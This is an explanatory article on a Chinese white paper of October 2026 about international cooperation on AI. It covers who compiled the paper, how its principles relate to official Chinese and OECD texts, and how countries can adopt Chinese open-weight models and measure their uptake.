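# The October 2026 white paper on China's international cooperation in AI application and governance

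## What is the white paper, and does it state Chinese government policy?

The *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance* (中国人工智能国际应用与治理合作白皮书) surveys the artificial intelligence projects, training and rule-making that Chinese institutions share with other countries, and proposes more such cooperation. A school at a Beijing university and a cooperation centre compiled it with 24 other institutions, and it came out in Beijing on 31 October 2026.

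The Chinese government did not write the white paper, although several of the institutions involved are close to it. Foreign readers may assume otherwise because the government publishes white papers of its own. The fullest press account, *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance Released*, appeared in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. It begins with "China's principle on developing AI" and names the compilers only in the last paragraph, so a reader who stops halfway could think the government wrote the paper.

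### The release

The occasion was the main forum of the 2026 AI+ Conference, or GAI+C, an industry meeting that ran from 30 October to 1 November. "AI+" is also the name of a government drive to spread AI through the economy, so the organisers took their title from official vocabulary. The Beijing News reporters 张 and 程 (2026), in *从创新链到应用链，2026人工智能+大会共探AI产业化路径*, name five hosts:

- the Beijing AI association
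- Zhongguancun Development Group, a state-owned company that develops Zhongguancun, the technology quarter in the north-west of the capital
- the Jiuyuan consortium, which works on software for Chinese-made AI chips
- a second development company, for the Zhongguancun science district
- a national centre in Beijing that helps universities move AI research into industry

Zhongguancun Development Group seems to have played the largest role. Its chair, Li Yan, told the audience that the group led the founding of the Beijing AI association in March 2026 and helped set up the organisation that runs the technology transfer centre. The group is therefore one of the five hosts and has ties to two others.

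No ministry is on the list. 中国新闻网's *2026 GAI+C大会在京举行 启动“央企人工智能场景共创伙伴计划”* (2026), a report by the state-run China News Service, mentions one government official among the speakers: Zhang Guangming, a deputy head of Haidian, the Beijing district that contains Zhongguancun.

Most of the forum had little to do with other countries. Zheng Weimin, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs the Jiuyuan consortium, gave the keynote on a common software layer that would let the same code run on different Chinese chips. The organisers launched a partnership plan in which large state-owned firms, including China Electronics, bring practical problems to AI companies such as Zhipu. Qujing Technology (趋境科技) presented a design for running large models on a mixture of Chinese chips. Qingyan Technology (清雁科技) worked with Beihang University and others on ReAct-Manip, a benchmark with 16 kinds of task that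 measures whether a robot improves with practice.

The white paper was a fairly small item in this setting. The China News Service put the partnership plan in its headline and gave the paper half a sentence. *2026“人工智能+”大会在北京开幕* (蒋, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, gave it one sentence, as a display of typical cooperation between China and other countries. The paper was placed between a package of chip software and a robotics test, where a government would be unlikely to announce a new policy to the world.

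### What it contains, and whether anyone can read it

According to the Beijing News, the white paper covers a system of ideas, China's core capabilities, practical results and a vision of future cooperation. A more detailed account in the Science and Technology Daily fits that outline. The paper's principles are that AI should put people first and serve good ends, and that cooperation should be open, secure, inclusive and marked by solidarity. The paper describes a shared technological foundation of models, computing power and corpus data (text and other material used to train models). It also traces how China moved from exporting single technologies and hardware to offering complete industry solutions and, later, open-source models, tools and training. Its cases include farm machinery in Brazil, eye screening in Africa and a weather-warning system. It proposes four paths for cooperation: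 sharing technological capabilities, working together in sectors that affect people's livelihoods, coordinating on security governance, and building capacity.

*Capacity-building* means helping a country gain the people, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI itself, rather than selling it a finished service. Most of the cases concern the *Global South*, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. These countries have little *computing power*, the chips and data centres needed to train AI models and run them day to day. The Xinhua reporters 魏 and 周 (2026), in *中国为推进人工智能全球治理和国际合作贡献智慧力量*, cite an estimate that all of Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. In Chinese sources, "open-source models" usually means what specialists call *open-weight models*. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model,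 but the developer may well keep the training data private.

The full text does not appear to be public. Web searches for the exact Chinese title, with and without the names of Renmin University and its Gaoling School, turned up no copy as of early December 2026, and the Science and Technology Daily gives no link to one. The compilers may have handed out copies at the forum or may still post the paper. For now, outsiders know its contents only from news reports, the longest of which runs to a few hundred words, so the paper may cover subjects that the reports omit. Outsiders also cannot check where the compilers got their figures or which of the 26 institutions wrote which part.

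### Who compiled it

The Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2019, is a teaching and research school of Renmin University of China, a public university in Beijing under the Ministry of Education. Gaoling is the Chinese name of the investment firm Hillhouse, whose founder, Zhang Lei, supported the school with a donation. Like every leading public university in China, Renmin has leaders appointed by the authorities and a Communist Party committee at the top of its management. The university advises government and trains many future officials, but neither it nor the school can make policy. The university also has a stake in the paper's contents, because one of the cases is a legal language model that the university released.

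The other lead compiler, the China-SCO Countries AI Application Cooperation Center, is closer to the government. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a Eurasian intergovernmental body that includes China, Russia, India and Central Asian states. Six countries founded it in Shanghai in June 2001, and Xinhua's *China, SCO members deepen basic education cooperation, with AI in focus* (2026) describes it as the world's largest comprehensive regional organisation by area and population.

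Despite its name, the centre appears to be a Chinese body for dealing with SCO countries rather than an organ of the SCO. The plan for it dates from a forum in Tianjin on 29 May 2025, where China invited the other members to help build it, according to Xinhua's *China invites SCO member states to jointly build AI application center* (2025). The plan's aims included training, industrial cooperation and open-source services. Huang Ru, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, spoke at the forum. On 2 June 2026, the SCO's Secretary General, Nurlan Yermekbayev, met the centre's director, Pan Jingyu. According to the SCO (2026), Yermekbayev praised the Chinese side's decision to establish the centre and offered to set up ties between it and the Secretariat, which would be unusual if the centre were part of the SCO.

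Pan told Yermekbayev that the centre came from an initiative of President Xi Jinping, who voiced it at an SCO meeting in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. The plan from the forum is three months older than that. Probably Xi gave the highest backing to a project that officials already had in hand. (The SCO's English name for the centre differs a little from the one in the Science and Technology Daily, but the two are very likely the same body.)

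On 31 October 2025, exactly a year before the white paper came out, NDRC leaders and representatives of Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology quarter, visited the SCO Secretariat to discuss cooperation in higher education, science and technology, including AI. The SCO's account of the meeting (2025) does not mention the centre, so it does not prove that the NDRC runs the centre. It does show that the three bodies were discussing cooperation on AI well before the 2026 conference.

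China has made such centres a regular tool of its diplomacy. In early June 2026 it opened two with Malaysia, one in Qinzhou in southern China and one in Kuala Lumpur, as 魏 and 周 report. In July it pledged to build AI application cooperation centres for six groupings of countries, including the African Union, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the SCO. *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单*, by the China News Service reporter 王 (2026), presents this pledge as part of a package of Chinese offers to developing countries. According to Brasil de Fato's *China anuncia centro de IA e 100 projetos de cooperação* (2026), Xi announced at the start of September that China would create an international AI cooperation centre with the SCO countries. It is unclear whether he meant a new body or a larger version of the one that Pan directs.

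The Science and Technology Daily names only one of the 24 co-compilers, the NDRC's International Cooperation Center. The Beijing News says the Gaoling School, the China-SCO centre and other bodies "jointly initiated" (联合发起) the white paper, without specifying who wrote it.

### The two kinds of Chinese white paper

The Chinese word for white paper, 白皮书, covers two very different kinds of document. The State Council Information Office, an arm of China's cabinet, has published one kind in the government's name since 1991. These papers set out official positions on matters such as human rights, defence and trade.

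The other sort of white paper can come from almost any organization. Chinese universities, research institutes, companies and trade associations all publish them, and an English reader would call them industry reports. One example is the 2022 *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The paper surveys AI policy, technology, applications and governance in China and abroad, and forecasts that innovation, engineering and trustworthiness will shape the field's next stage. Its preface ends with "We welcome your criticisms and corrections for any shortcomings", an invitation that government policy statements don't usually make. CAICT is arguably closer to a ministry than the Gaoling School is, but its report is still an institute's research, because a tie to the state does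 not by itself make a white paper a government statement.

The October 2026 paper is of this second kind. It contrasts with a government white paper from the same year that also deals with AI, for which the State Council Information Office held a press conference on 17 June 2026. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the government paper's English title as *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. AI is one of its many subjects. In *中国政府发布白皮书，推动人工智能全球治理*, the Science and Technology Daily reporter 刘 (2026) mentions others, including climate, food and energy security, terrorism and cyberattacks, and notes that the government counts the misuse of AI among the new security risks.

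| | White paper of 31 October 2026 | State Council Information Office white paper of 17 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A university school and a cooperation centre, with 24 co-compilers | The Chinese government, through its information office |
| Launch | The main forum of an industry conference | A government press conference with the foreign minister |
| Authority | That of the institutions that compiled it | An official statement of China's positions |
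| Legal force | None | None of its own |

Neither document is law. In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee make laws, and the State Council and its ministries issue binding regulations. Neither kind of white paper imposes duties on anyone, and a foreign partner could not enforce a promise made in one.

The two documents differ in who has to answer for them. The National Business Daily report *国家发展改革委：中国将探索开展人工智能监管合作，共同防范人工智能安全风险* (周, 2026) describes the June document as setting out China's goals, principled positions and plans of action, guided by Xi Jinping's political doctrine. At the launch, Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who also sits on the Party's Politburo, invited other countries to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China was then preparing. Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the NDRC, said China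 would explore cooperation with other countries on regulating AI. Foreign diplomats can quote such statements back to the officials who made them, but if they quote the October paper, Chinese officials can truthfully reply that a university wrote it.

The Science and Technology Daily made this distinction in its headlines. In June it wrote that "the Chinese government" (中国政府) had issued a white paper. In November its English headline reported that a white paper on China's cooperation had been "Released", without naming an issuer.

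### How far it can stand for government policy

One could argue that the white paper is official in all but name, since public universities in China answer to the Party, the China-SCO centre stems from Xi's own initiative, and part of the planning agency's system helped with the text. This argument has some merit. Institutions in this position do not publish documents on foreign cooperation that contradict the government's line, and the white paper's reported principles are close to the official ones. In June, for instance, Zhou Haibing listed the aims of China's approach as AI for good, security and controllability, and fair access for all, and the October white paper uses much the same words.

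But a document can agree with government policy without having the power to set it, as a state-owned company's annual report does. The NDRC had already stated policy on this subject on 17 July 2026, when it and other government departments issued an action plan on AI cooperation and development. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports eight areas of action in the plan, including data, computing power, talent, and rules and standards. The plan, which carries the departments' names, covers much of the same ground as the white paper.

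The involvement of the NDRC's International Cooperation Center is therefore only weak evidence that the paper states government policy. The centre is a public institution under the commission, with its own staff and its own work in research and international exchange. It is not one of the departments that draft and issue the commission's policies. Its name on the paper shows that people within the NDRC's system knew of the project and were willing to have their institution appear in it, so the paper is unlikely to conflict with the commission's line. But it does not show that the commission approved the text, let alone that it will fund the projects or follow the proposed paths. It is also unknown how much the centre contributed. As a co-compiler, it may have drafted a chapter or supplied only a single case and its logo.

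A reader who wants to know what Beijing has committed itself to can best find out by checking each of the white paper's claims against government documents. Where the white paper repeats an official principle, the official text is the one to cite. Where it goes further, as it may in its proposals or its reported results for particular projects, the claim has only the compilers' authority behind it. On security, for example, Zhou promised in June to "explore" joint work on regulation. That is a government position, though a weak one, and the white paper's call for coordination on security governance does not strengthen it.

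## What do its principles mean, and where do they come from?

All six of the white paper's reported principles appear in a speech that Xi Jinping gave on 17 July 2026, three and a half months before the paper came out. He was opening the World AI Conference, a yearly industry and diplomatic gathering in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) urged all countries to take "a people-centered approach" and to develop AI "for the positive and for good". He then made four "observations", on openness and win-win, secure and controllable AI, inclusiveness, and solidarity. The Science and Technology Daily lists the white paper's principles in the same order and in almost the same English.

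The newspaper's reporters may have borrowed the official translation of the speech, so the matching English is weak evidence by itself that the principles came from there. The matching order is better evidence, because six ideas are unlikely to fall into the same sequence by chance, and Chinese institutions usually repeat the leader's most recent formula. The full text may explain the principles at greater length, but nothing in the press reports suggests that it adds a new one.

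### Earlier versions

Most of the ideas are older than the speech. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a statement of principles from October 2023, contains both "people-centered" and "AI for good". The Shanghai Declaration, which the World AI Conference issued in July 2024, pairs them as 以人为本、智能向善, as officials have done ever since. A year later the conference published a second text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in English. Its six principles overlap with Xi's but are not the same.

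| Principle | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Xi's speech, July 2026 | White paper, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-centred | Yes (以人为本) | As "in service of humanity" | Yes (以人为本) | Yes |
| For the positive and good | As "AI for good" (智能向善) | As "AI for good" | Yes (向上向善) | Yes |
| Openness and win-win | As equality and mutual benefit | As open cooperation | Yes (开放共赢) | Yes |
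| Secure and controllable | Yes, in several clauses | Yes (安全可控) | Yes (安全可控) | Yes |
| Inclusiveness between cultures | Not as a separate principle | Not in the list, but in a point on data | Yes (包容并蓄) | Yes |
| Solidarity | As a voice and aid for developing countries | In the preamble | Yes (和衷共济) | Yes |
| Respect for national sovereignty | Yes | Yes | Not by name | Not reported |

The most noticeable difference is sovereignty, which has its own clause in the 2023 Initiative and comes second in the 2025 list, but the word does not appear in the speech. This probably doesn't mean China has dropped the idea, since Xi presented the 2023 Initiative as the start of China's work in this field.

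### What each principle means

The Chinese for "people-centred", 以人为本, literally means taking people as the root. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, made it a slogan of domestic policy in the 2000s, long before anyone applied it to AI. The 2023 Initiative makes human well-being the goal of AI, provided that AI keeps society safe and respects "the rights and interests of humanity". The English version has "social security" for the first condition, but the Chinese, 社会安全, refers to public safety. The Action Plan applies this principle to public bodies, which should lead in using reliable AI in health care, education and transport, and should regularly assess the safety of those systems.

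"For the positive and good" is the only principle whose wording has clearly changed. The older phrase, 智能向善, means roughly "intelligence directed towards good" and is usually translated as "AI for good", which is also the name of a UN summit. Xinhua's Chinese text of the speech instead has 向上向善, "upwards and towards good". The 2023 text ties "good" to international law and to values including peace, development, justice, democracy and freedom. It would forbid governments to let terrorists or organised criminals misuse AI, and it calls on major powers to be prudent about military uses.

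That phrase has a history in Chinese internet regulation. Since March 2022, China has had binding rules for the algorithms that choose what people see online. In the translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, Article 6 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy" and move their algorithms "upwards and in the direction of good". In that setting, what counts as "good" depends in large part on which content the authorities approve of.

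The change probably means little, since officials seem to treat the two versions as interchangeable. The NDRC released its action plan on the same day as the speech, and Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the plan lists "AI for good" among the areas of action. The same report uses the older pair of phrases to praise a collection of ten cooperation projects that the NDRC released alongside the plan.

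"Openness and win-win" covers both technology and trade. Xi linked it to open source, sharing, and the use of AI in every industry. In the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, Huan Yu Ping (2026) contrasts it with "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games", a familiar Chinese description of American policy. The principle would forbid one country to cut another off from AI chips or software to hold it back.

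The principle would also require China to keep sharing its own models. The 2025 Action Plan limits this duty by promising an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology resources. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds it notable that he repeated the commitment to open source. Each generation of models is more expensive to train, which tempts companies to charge for access, and more capable models are riskier to release. In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models. Such restrictions would be hard to reconcile with the principle unless the government classed those models as sensitive.

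"Secure and controllable" (安全可控) has the widest range of meanings. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology. A government could satisfy the last by buying Chinese chips, without making any AI system safer. Xi's explanation was more specific, saying that AI should always remain under human control and that countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A country with no plan for a serious AI accident would not meet that standard.

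Xi also spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control" (失控), which Arcesati identifies as the first known time he had raised this risk about AI in particular. She is not convinced that China's leaders share many safety researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue its own goals. Under the same heading, Xi objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, so the principle is partly about safety and partly another complaint about export controls.

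English readers are most likely to misunderstand "inclusiveness". In English-language writing on AI, it usually means that poor people, women or minorities should share in the benefits. Xi's term, 包容并蓄, is about civilisations. It means that AI should not wear away the cultures of different countries, and that people should use it to understand one another better. (The Action Plan's English list also includes "inclusiveness", but as a translation of 普惠, benefits for everyone, which is closer to the usual English sense.) In practice, the cultural principle would call for training data in more languages. In its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, announced in September 2024, China offered to develop such data with other countries to preserve "linguistic and cultural diversity".

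"Solidarity" translates 和衷共济, an idiom about people crossing a river together with one mind. In the speech it stands for working through the United Nations, aligning national rules and technical standards, and helping the Global South build its own capacity. Xi warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries were left behind. This principle would require rich AI powers to give practical help, and Xi gave figures for China's share, including training places and weather-warning systems. It would also count against letting a small group of allies set the world's AI rules.

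### Sovereignty and equal rights

Two clauses of the 2023 Initiative explain much of its appeal to governments outside the West. China (2025) included the full text, in Chinese and English, in a contribution to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

The first principle is that anyone who provides AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. The Foreign Ministry's Chinese text also says that providers should accept the jurisdiction of those laws (接受他国法律管辖), which the English text does not. The principle also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, or interfere in another country's internal affairs, "social systems and social order".

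This clause protects a state against outsiders. A government could cite it against a foreign company whose chatbot spread lies during an election. It could also cite it against a chatbot that accurately described the government's own abuses, if officials decided the answers disturbed social order. The clause does not cover a government's use of AI on its own citizens, although other parts of the Initiative call for privacy and an end to discrimination.

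A case in Italy shows how little the clause binds Chinese companies in practice. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek, a popular Chinese chatbot, how they handled personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them (Garante, 2025). The Garante found otherwise, restricted their processing of Italian users' data, and opened an investigation. DeepSeek is a private firm and did not sign the Initiative, so the Chinese government did not break its word. But under the Chinese text, providers should accept the jurisdiction of other countries' laws, and the Garante had to rely on European law because it could not have enforced this through the Initiative.

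The other clause gives all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", equal rights to develop and use AI. "Social system" is diplomatic language for how a country organises its politics and economy, so under this clause a one-party state has the same claim to the technology as a democracy. It also rejects "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that break up the supply chain. The text names no country, but the United States had tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China in the same week of October 2023.

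This right belongs to the state, so a country could invoke it against an export ban. A citizen could not use it to challenge a ministry that blocked a foreign AI service, and the sovereignty clause would support the block. The right still appeals to small countries with few chips, because it treats access to AI as an entitlement rather than a favour from the countries that have it.

### "People-centred" and "human-centred"

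Western governments use very similar words. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. One of the standard's five principles originally had the heading "Human-centred values and fairness". In 2024, the members changed the heading to respect for "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" and moved "human-centred values" into the paragraph below it.

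The rest of that paragraph shows what the OECD members mean by the term. The OECD's revised *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists freedom, dignity, the autonomy of individuals, privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. It also calls for action against misinformation amplified by AI, "while respecting freedom of expression". Under its transparency principle, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. In this usage, the person at the centre is an individual who may have a complaint, possibly against the state.

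China's Initiative also covers privacy, non-discrimination and human oversight, and it uses the words "democracy" and "freedom". It differs from the OECD's principles mostly in emphasis. The Initiative usually refers to the rights of "humanity", of "various groups" or of countries. It calls for rules on ethics and accountability, but provides no way for a person who loses a job or a loan because of an algorithm's decision to contest it. None of the OECD's five principles is about national sovereignty.

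Both the Chinese texts and the OECD's principles include development, and the OECD's first principle is about inclusive growth and sustainable development. The Chinese texts are distinctive in their focus on the development of countries. The Capacity-Building Action Plan names sovereign equality and development as its first two principles and "people-centred" as its third, and it is mainly concerned with the gap between countries. On this view, a person in Niger is better off chiefly because Niger has AI of its own.

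UN texts endorse both development and human rights. At a UN summit in Geneva in 2003, governments declared that they wanted a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" information society, and in the same sentence upheld the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution drafted by the United States that refers to "human-centric" AI and to human rights throughout a system's life cycle. In July it adopted a Chinese draft on capacity-building. Both passed without a vote, so China and the United States accepted each other's language, and each can now quote the UN in support of its own emphasis.

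### Are the principles too general to constrain anyone?

Critics have complained that language of this kind is too vague to bind anyone and that it lets the state decide what counts as good. China's rules on algorithms are a useful test of both complaints because they have given some of the same phrases legal force.

The critics wrote while the rules were still a draft. Fortune (2021) argued that the regulator was unlikely to define terms such as "positive energy", and that loose definitions would give it "broad cover" to act against companies as it liked. Companies would also censor themselves, it argued, because they would never know exactly what was allowed. The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) approved of much of the draft, including its measures against gaming addiction, but called the passages on mainstream values and the "direction of good" an overreach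 and a sign of a paternalistic, authoritarian state. The final version kept both passages.

So the second complaint is stronger than the first, at least inside China. Vague words can constrain a company severely when an official has the power to interpret them and to punish. They can also appear alongside quite exact duties. *What China’s Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, from ISD, a London-based research group on extremism and disinformation, notes that the rules apply "positive energy" to particular places, such as front pages, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows, and ban discriminatory labels in user profiles. The rules also oblige companies to let people switch recommendations off, which a Chinese commentary available in translation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, welcomed as a global first. Users can check for themselves whether a service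 has an off switch, but only the regulator can decide whether a list of popular searches is positive enough.

Between countries, however, the first complaint is stronger, because nobody has the power to tell a government that its AI is not "for good". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that the July documents will persuade people that China would put its promises of diversity and equality above its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, to depend less on Chinese models. Xi's principle of inclusiveness, taken literally, would support the project, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine that Beijing would. Chinese officials could reply that the principle protects the cultures of countries and that Taiwan is not one, but that reply would tend to confirm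 that the principle's meaning depends on who applies it.

The usual defence of broad wording is that governments with different political systems could not agree on anything narrower. In the official version of this argument, given by 魏 and 周, China looks for the "greatest common divisor" (最大公约数) of consensus on AI, meaning the most that everyone can accept. A People's Daily commentary from the same week quotes Li Yiqing, a UN researcher on social development, who praises China for bringing more countries into the discussion of rules. Her praise is weak evidence because a party newspaper selected it, but the argument for broad wording doesn't depend on it.

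The OECD's experience supports the argument better. Its members wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". In June 2019, a month after OECD members adopted it, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from it. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which would be very unlikely to have welcomed a detailed code on free expression. Costigan herself makes a related point about Xi's speech. Officials in Washington tend to dismiss its lines about cultural diversity, but Xi was not speaking to them. Most countries have no advanced AI companies, and their leaders may care more about a promise that they will not be shut out than about an exact definition of "good".

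This defence convincingly explains why the principles are broad, but it is not evidence that they constrain governments that have agreed to them. The OECD text is not binding either, but it has the advantage of requiring a committee to report on how governments have carried it out, first after five years and regularly after that. The first report, in 2024, led members to make several passages more specific, including by adding that there should be ways to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that threatens to cause undue harm. Neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan provides for such a review, so a government that endorses them does not have to show what it did as a result.

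## What technology does China offer other countries?

Chinese companies and institutes offer other countries AI models that anyone can download, hardware to run them, and some help with the data needed to adapt them. The models are the strongest part of the offer, because the best are only months behind the leading American systems and cost much less to use. Chips are the weakest, because American export controls have left China short of advanced chips and Chinese chips are harder to write software for.

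According to the Science and Technology Daily, the white paper treats models, computing power and corpus data as one "shared technological foundation".

### Models, computing power and corpus data

A language model is a program whose answers depend on billions of stored numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by having computers adjust these numbers repeatedly while processing huge amounts of text. Training takes a great deal of computing power for weeks or months, and running the finished model takes some for as long as people use it. Developers need an enormous general collection of corpus data to train a model from nothing, but they can use a fairly small one to adapt a finished model to a language or profession and to measure how often its answers are wrong.

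Suppose that a health ministry in West Africa wants an assistant that answers midwives' questions in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers. With only one or two parts of the foundation, it would get stuck at different points:

| What the country has | What it can do | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Models only | Run small models on a few ordinary computers | Machines to serve thousands of midwives, and Hausa material to correct the model's mistakes |
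| Computing power only | Rent out its data centre | A model to run, and data to train one |
| Corpus data only | Preserve its languages, or license the data to foreign companies | Any AI system of its own |
| Models and computing power | Run a general assistant inside the country | Reliable answers in Hausa, and a way to test them |
| Models and corpus data | Adapt a model on rented machines | Control over the machines, their price and the place where patients' data ends up |
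| Computing power and corpus data | Train a small, weak model from nothing | A strong model to start from |

Every row also assumes that the country has engineers and a steady supply of electricity.

Models are easier to share than computing power, because a developer still has a model after others copy it. To share computing power, China has to sell or give away scarce equipment, or let foreigners use data centres in China over the internet. China Daily (2026) lists data centres in the mountains of Guizhou, in south-western China, among the country's contributions to AI elsewhere. A ministry in another country that relied on them would have to send its data to China. Corpus data is also easy to copy, but somebody has to collect it first, and little written text exists in many African and Asian languages. As an example of sharing corpus data, China Daily cites an AI translation centre for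 the languages of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

### From drones to downloadable models

Other reports describe projects that fit each of the white paper's three stages: exporting hardware, providing complete industry solutions, and sharing open models, tools, training and governance experience.

A 5,300-hectare farming project in Gaza Province, southern Mozambique, uses drones with BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. 魏 and 周 report that drones of this kind map fields, sow rice and spray pesticide in Mozambique. The farmers get a machine that does a few jobs well, but not the means to build or redesign it.

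Huawei has installed a complete industry solution for South Africa's railways. According to 魏 and 周, the system has reduced safety incidents and made inspection and maintenance more efficient, though they give no figures. A railway that buys such a system does not have to combine sensors, software and computers from different suppliers, but it would find Huawei hard to replace because a new supplier might have to change all of them at once.

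Singapore's national AI programme is building its main model on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Decoder, a German news site about AI. Singapore did not need a Chinese contractor, because Alibaba had already published the weights. But Singapore is rich and has plenty of engineers, so its experience is a poor guide to what Niger or Laos could do with the same weights.

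The earlier stages have continued alongside the later ones. Chinese firms still sell drones and railway systems, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's open models to African customers as part of its cloud service, which rents out computers over the internet. Huawei earns money from the rentals and can offer a popular model without having paid to train it.

### How a ministry would adopt an open-weight model

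The health ministry's engineers would first choose a model and download its files from a website such as Hugging Face, which is American, or ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. The download is usually free, because the developer has paid for the training and the website pays to store the files. DeepSeek, as The Decoder notes, published its model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. Once the ministry has its own copy, the developer cannot switch it off or raise its price.

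The engineers would then adapt the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short round of extra training on local examples. Here the examples would be questions from midwives with correct answers in Hausa. The ministry or a donor would have to pay for this, and much of the money would go to the nurses and linguists who write and check the examples. Hugging Face (2026) points out that open weights let governments do this work on local data under their own laws, so patients' records need not leave the country.

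Users still depend on the developer to some extent. Chinese developers seldom publish their training data, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that without data and code, the developer's decisions "become the defaults downstream". If the training text contained bad medical advice, the ministry would see the bad answers but could not trace them to that text.

Hosting, which means keeping the model running on a computer that midwives can reach, is the first large expense, and it depends heavily on the model's size. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes it as the world's largest open-source model by parameter count. At one byte per parameter, a common setting, one copy takes up 2.8 terabytes. A server with eight of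 Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory on the chips, so the ministry would need at least three such servers, each costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, would fit on a single H200 chip.

A ministry that cannot afford its own servers can rent them from a cloud company. It then depends on that company's prices, repairs and data protection, and if the company is Huawei, the ministry again depends on a Chinese supplier. It is still better off than a customer of a closed model, because it can move the same weights to another cloud. It loses much of this advantage if it builds its software around tools that only one cloud offers.

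The last step is maintenance, which is ongoing. The ministry has to pay engineers to fix security flaws, watch for errors and decide whether to move to newer models. Hugging Face cites research that developers' interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. The ministry could keep its old model for years, but if it switches, it has to repeat much of the adaptation and testing. It also relies on developers to keep publishing weights, which they have no duty to do. If the Chinese government restricted the release of new models, as some media have reported it may, the ministry's copy would still work but would fall further behind each year.

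Companies with good engineers can benefit greatly from this arrangement. The American firm Airbnb runs its customer service partly on Qwen, and according to 魏 and 周 this has cut the time to resolve a problem from nearly three hours to six seconds. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company uses Qwen for its quality, speed and price. A ministry without such engineers would probably find it easier to buy a finished service, but it would then depend on a supplier from the start.

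### Downloads and use

In July 2026, 魏 and 周 put the total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, but did not say which models or websites the figure covers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models and counts every request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download. By March 2026, it had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. The Chinese total had been 97 million a year earlier.

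These numbers do not necessarily contradict Xinhua's, which is four months newer and may include image models and Chinese websites such as ModelScope. Results depend heavily on what is counted. Chinese models have 56 percent of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's collection, but Hugging Face, which counts all the models on its site, puts their share over the past year at 41 percent. Counts of "derivatives", new models that developers make from an existing one, also vary. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen in a statement reported by Fortune (2026) in August. Hugging Face's autumn report gives a little over 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

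Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Software teams run automatic tests that may download the same small model each time, so one team can produce thousands of downloads without having a single user. A cloud company, however, can download a large model once and serve millions of people from its copy. Automatic testing inflates the figures for small models most. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's summer report, reports that among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1 percent. Kimi K3 is in the largest group, so its record size is weak evidence of how many people use it.

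Lambert and Brand argue that downloads still show the right trend because other data agree with them, including data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Among open models on the service, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reports that in the week from 3 August, Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and American models 9.17 trillion. These figures measure actual use, but OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Many large buyers of American models deal directly with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their tokens do not appear in the ranking.

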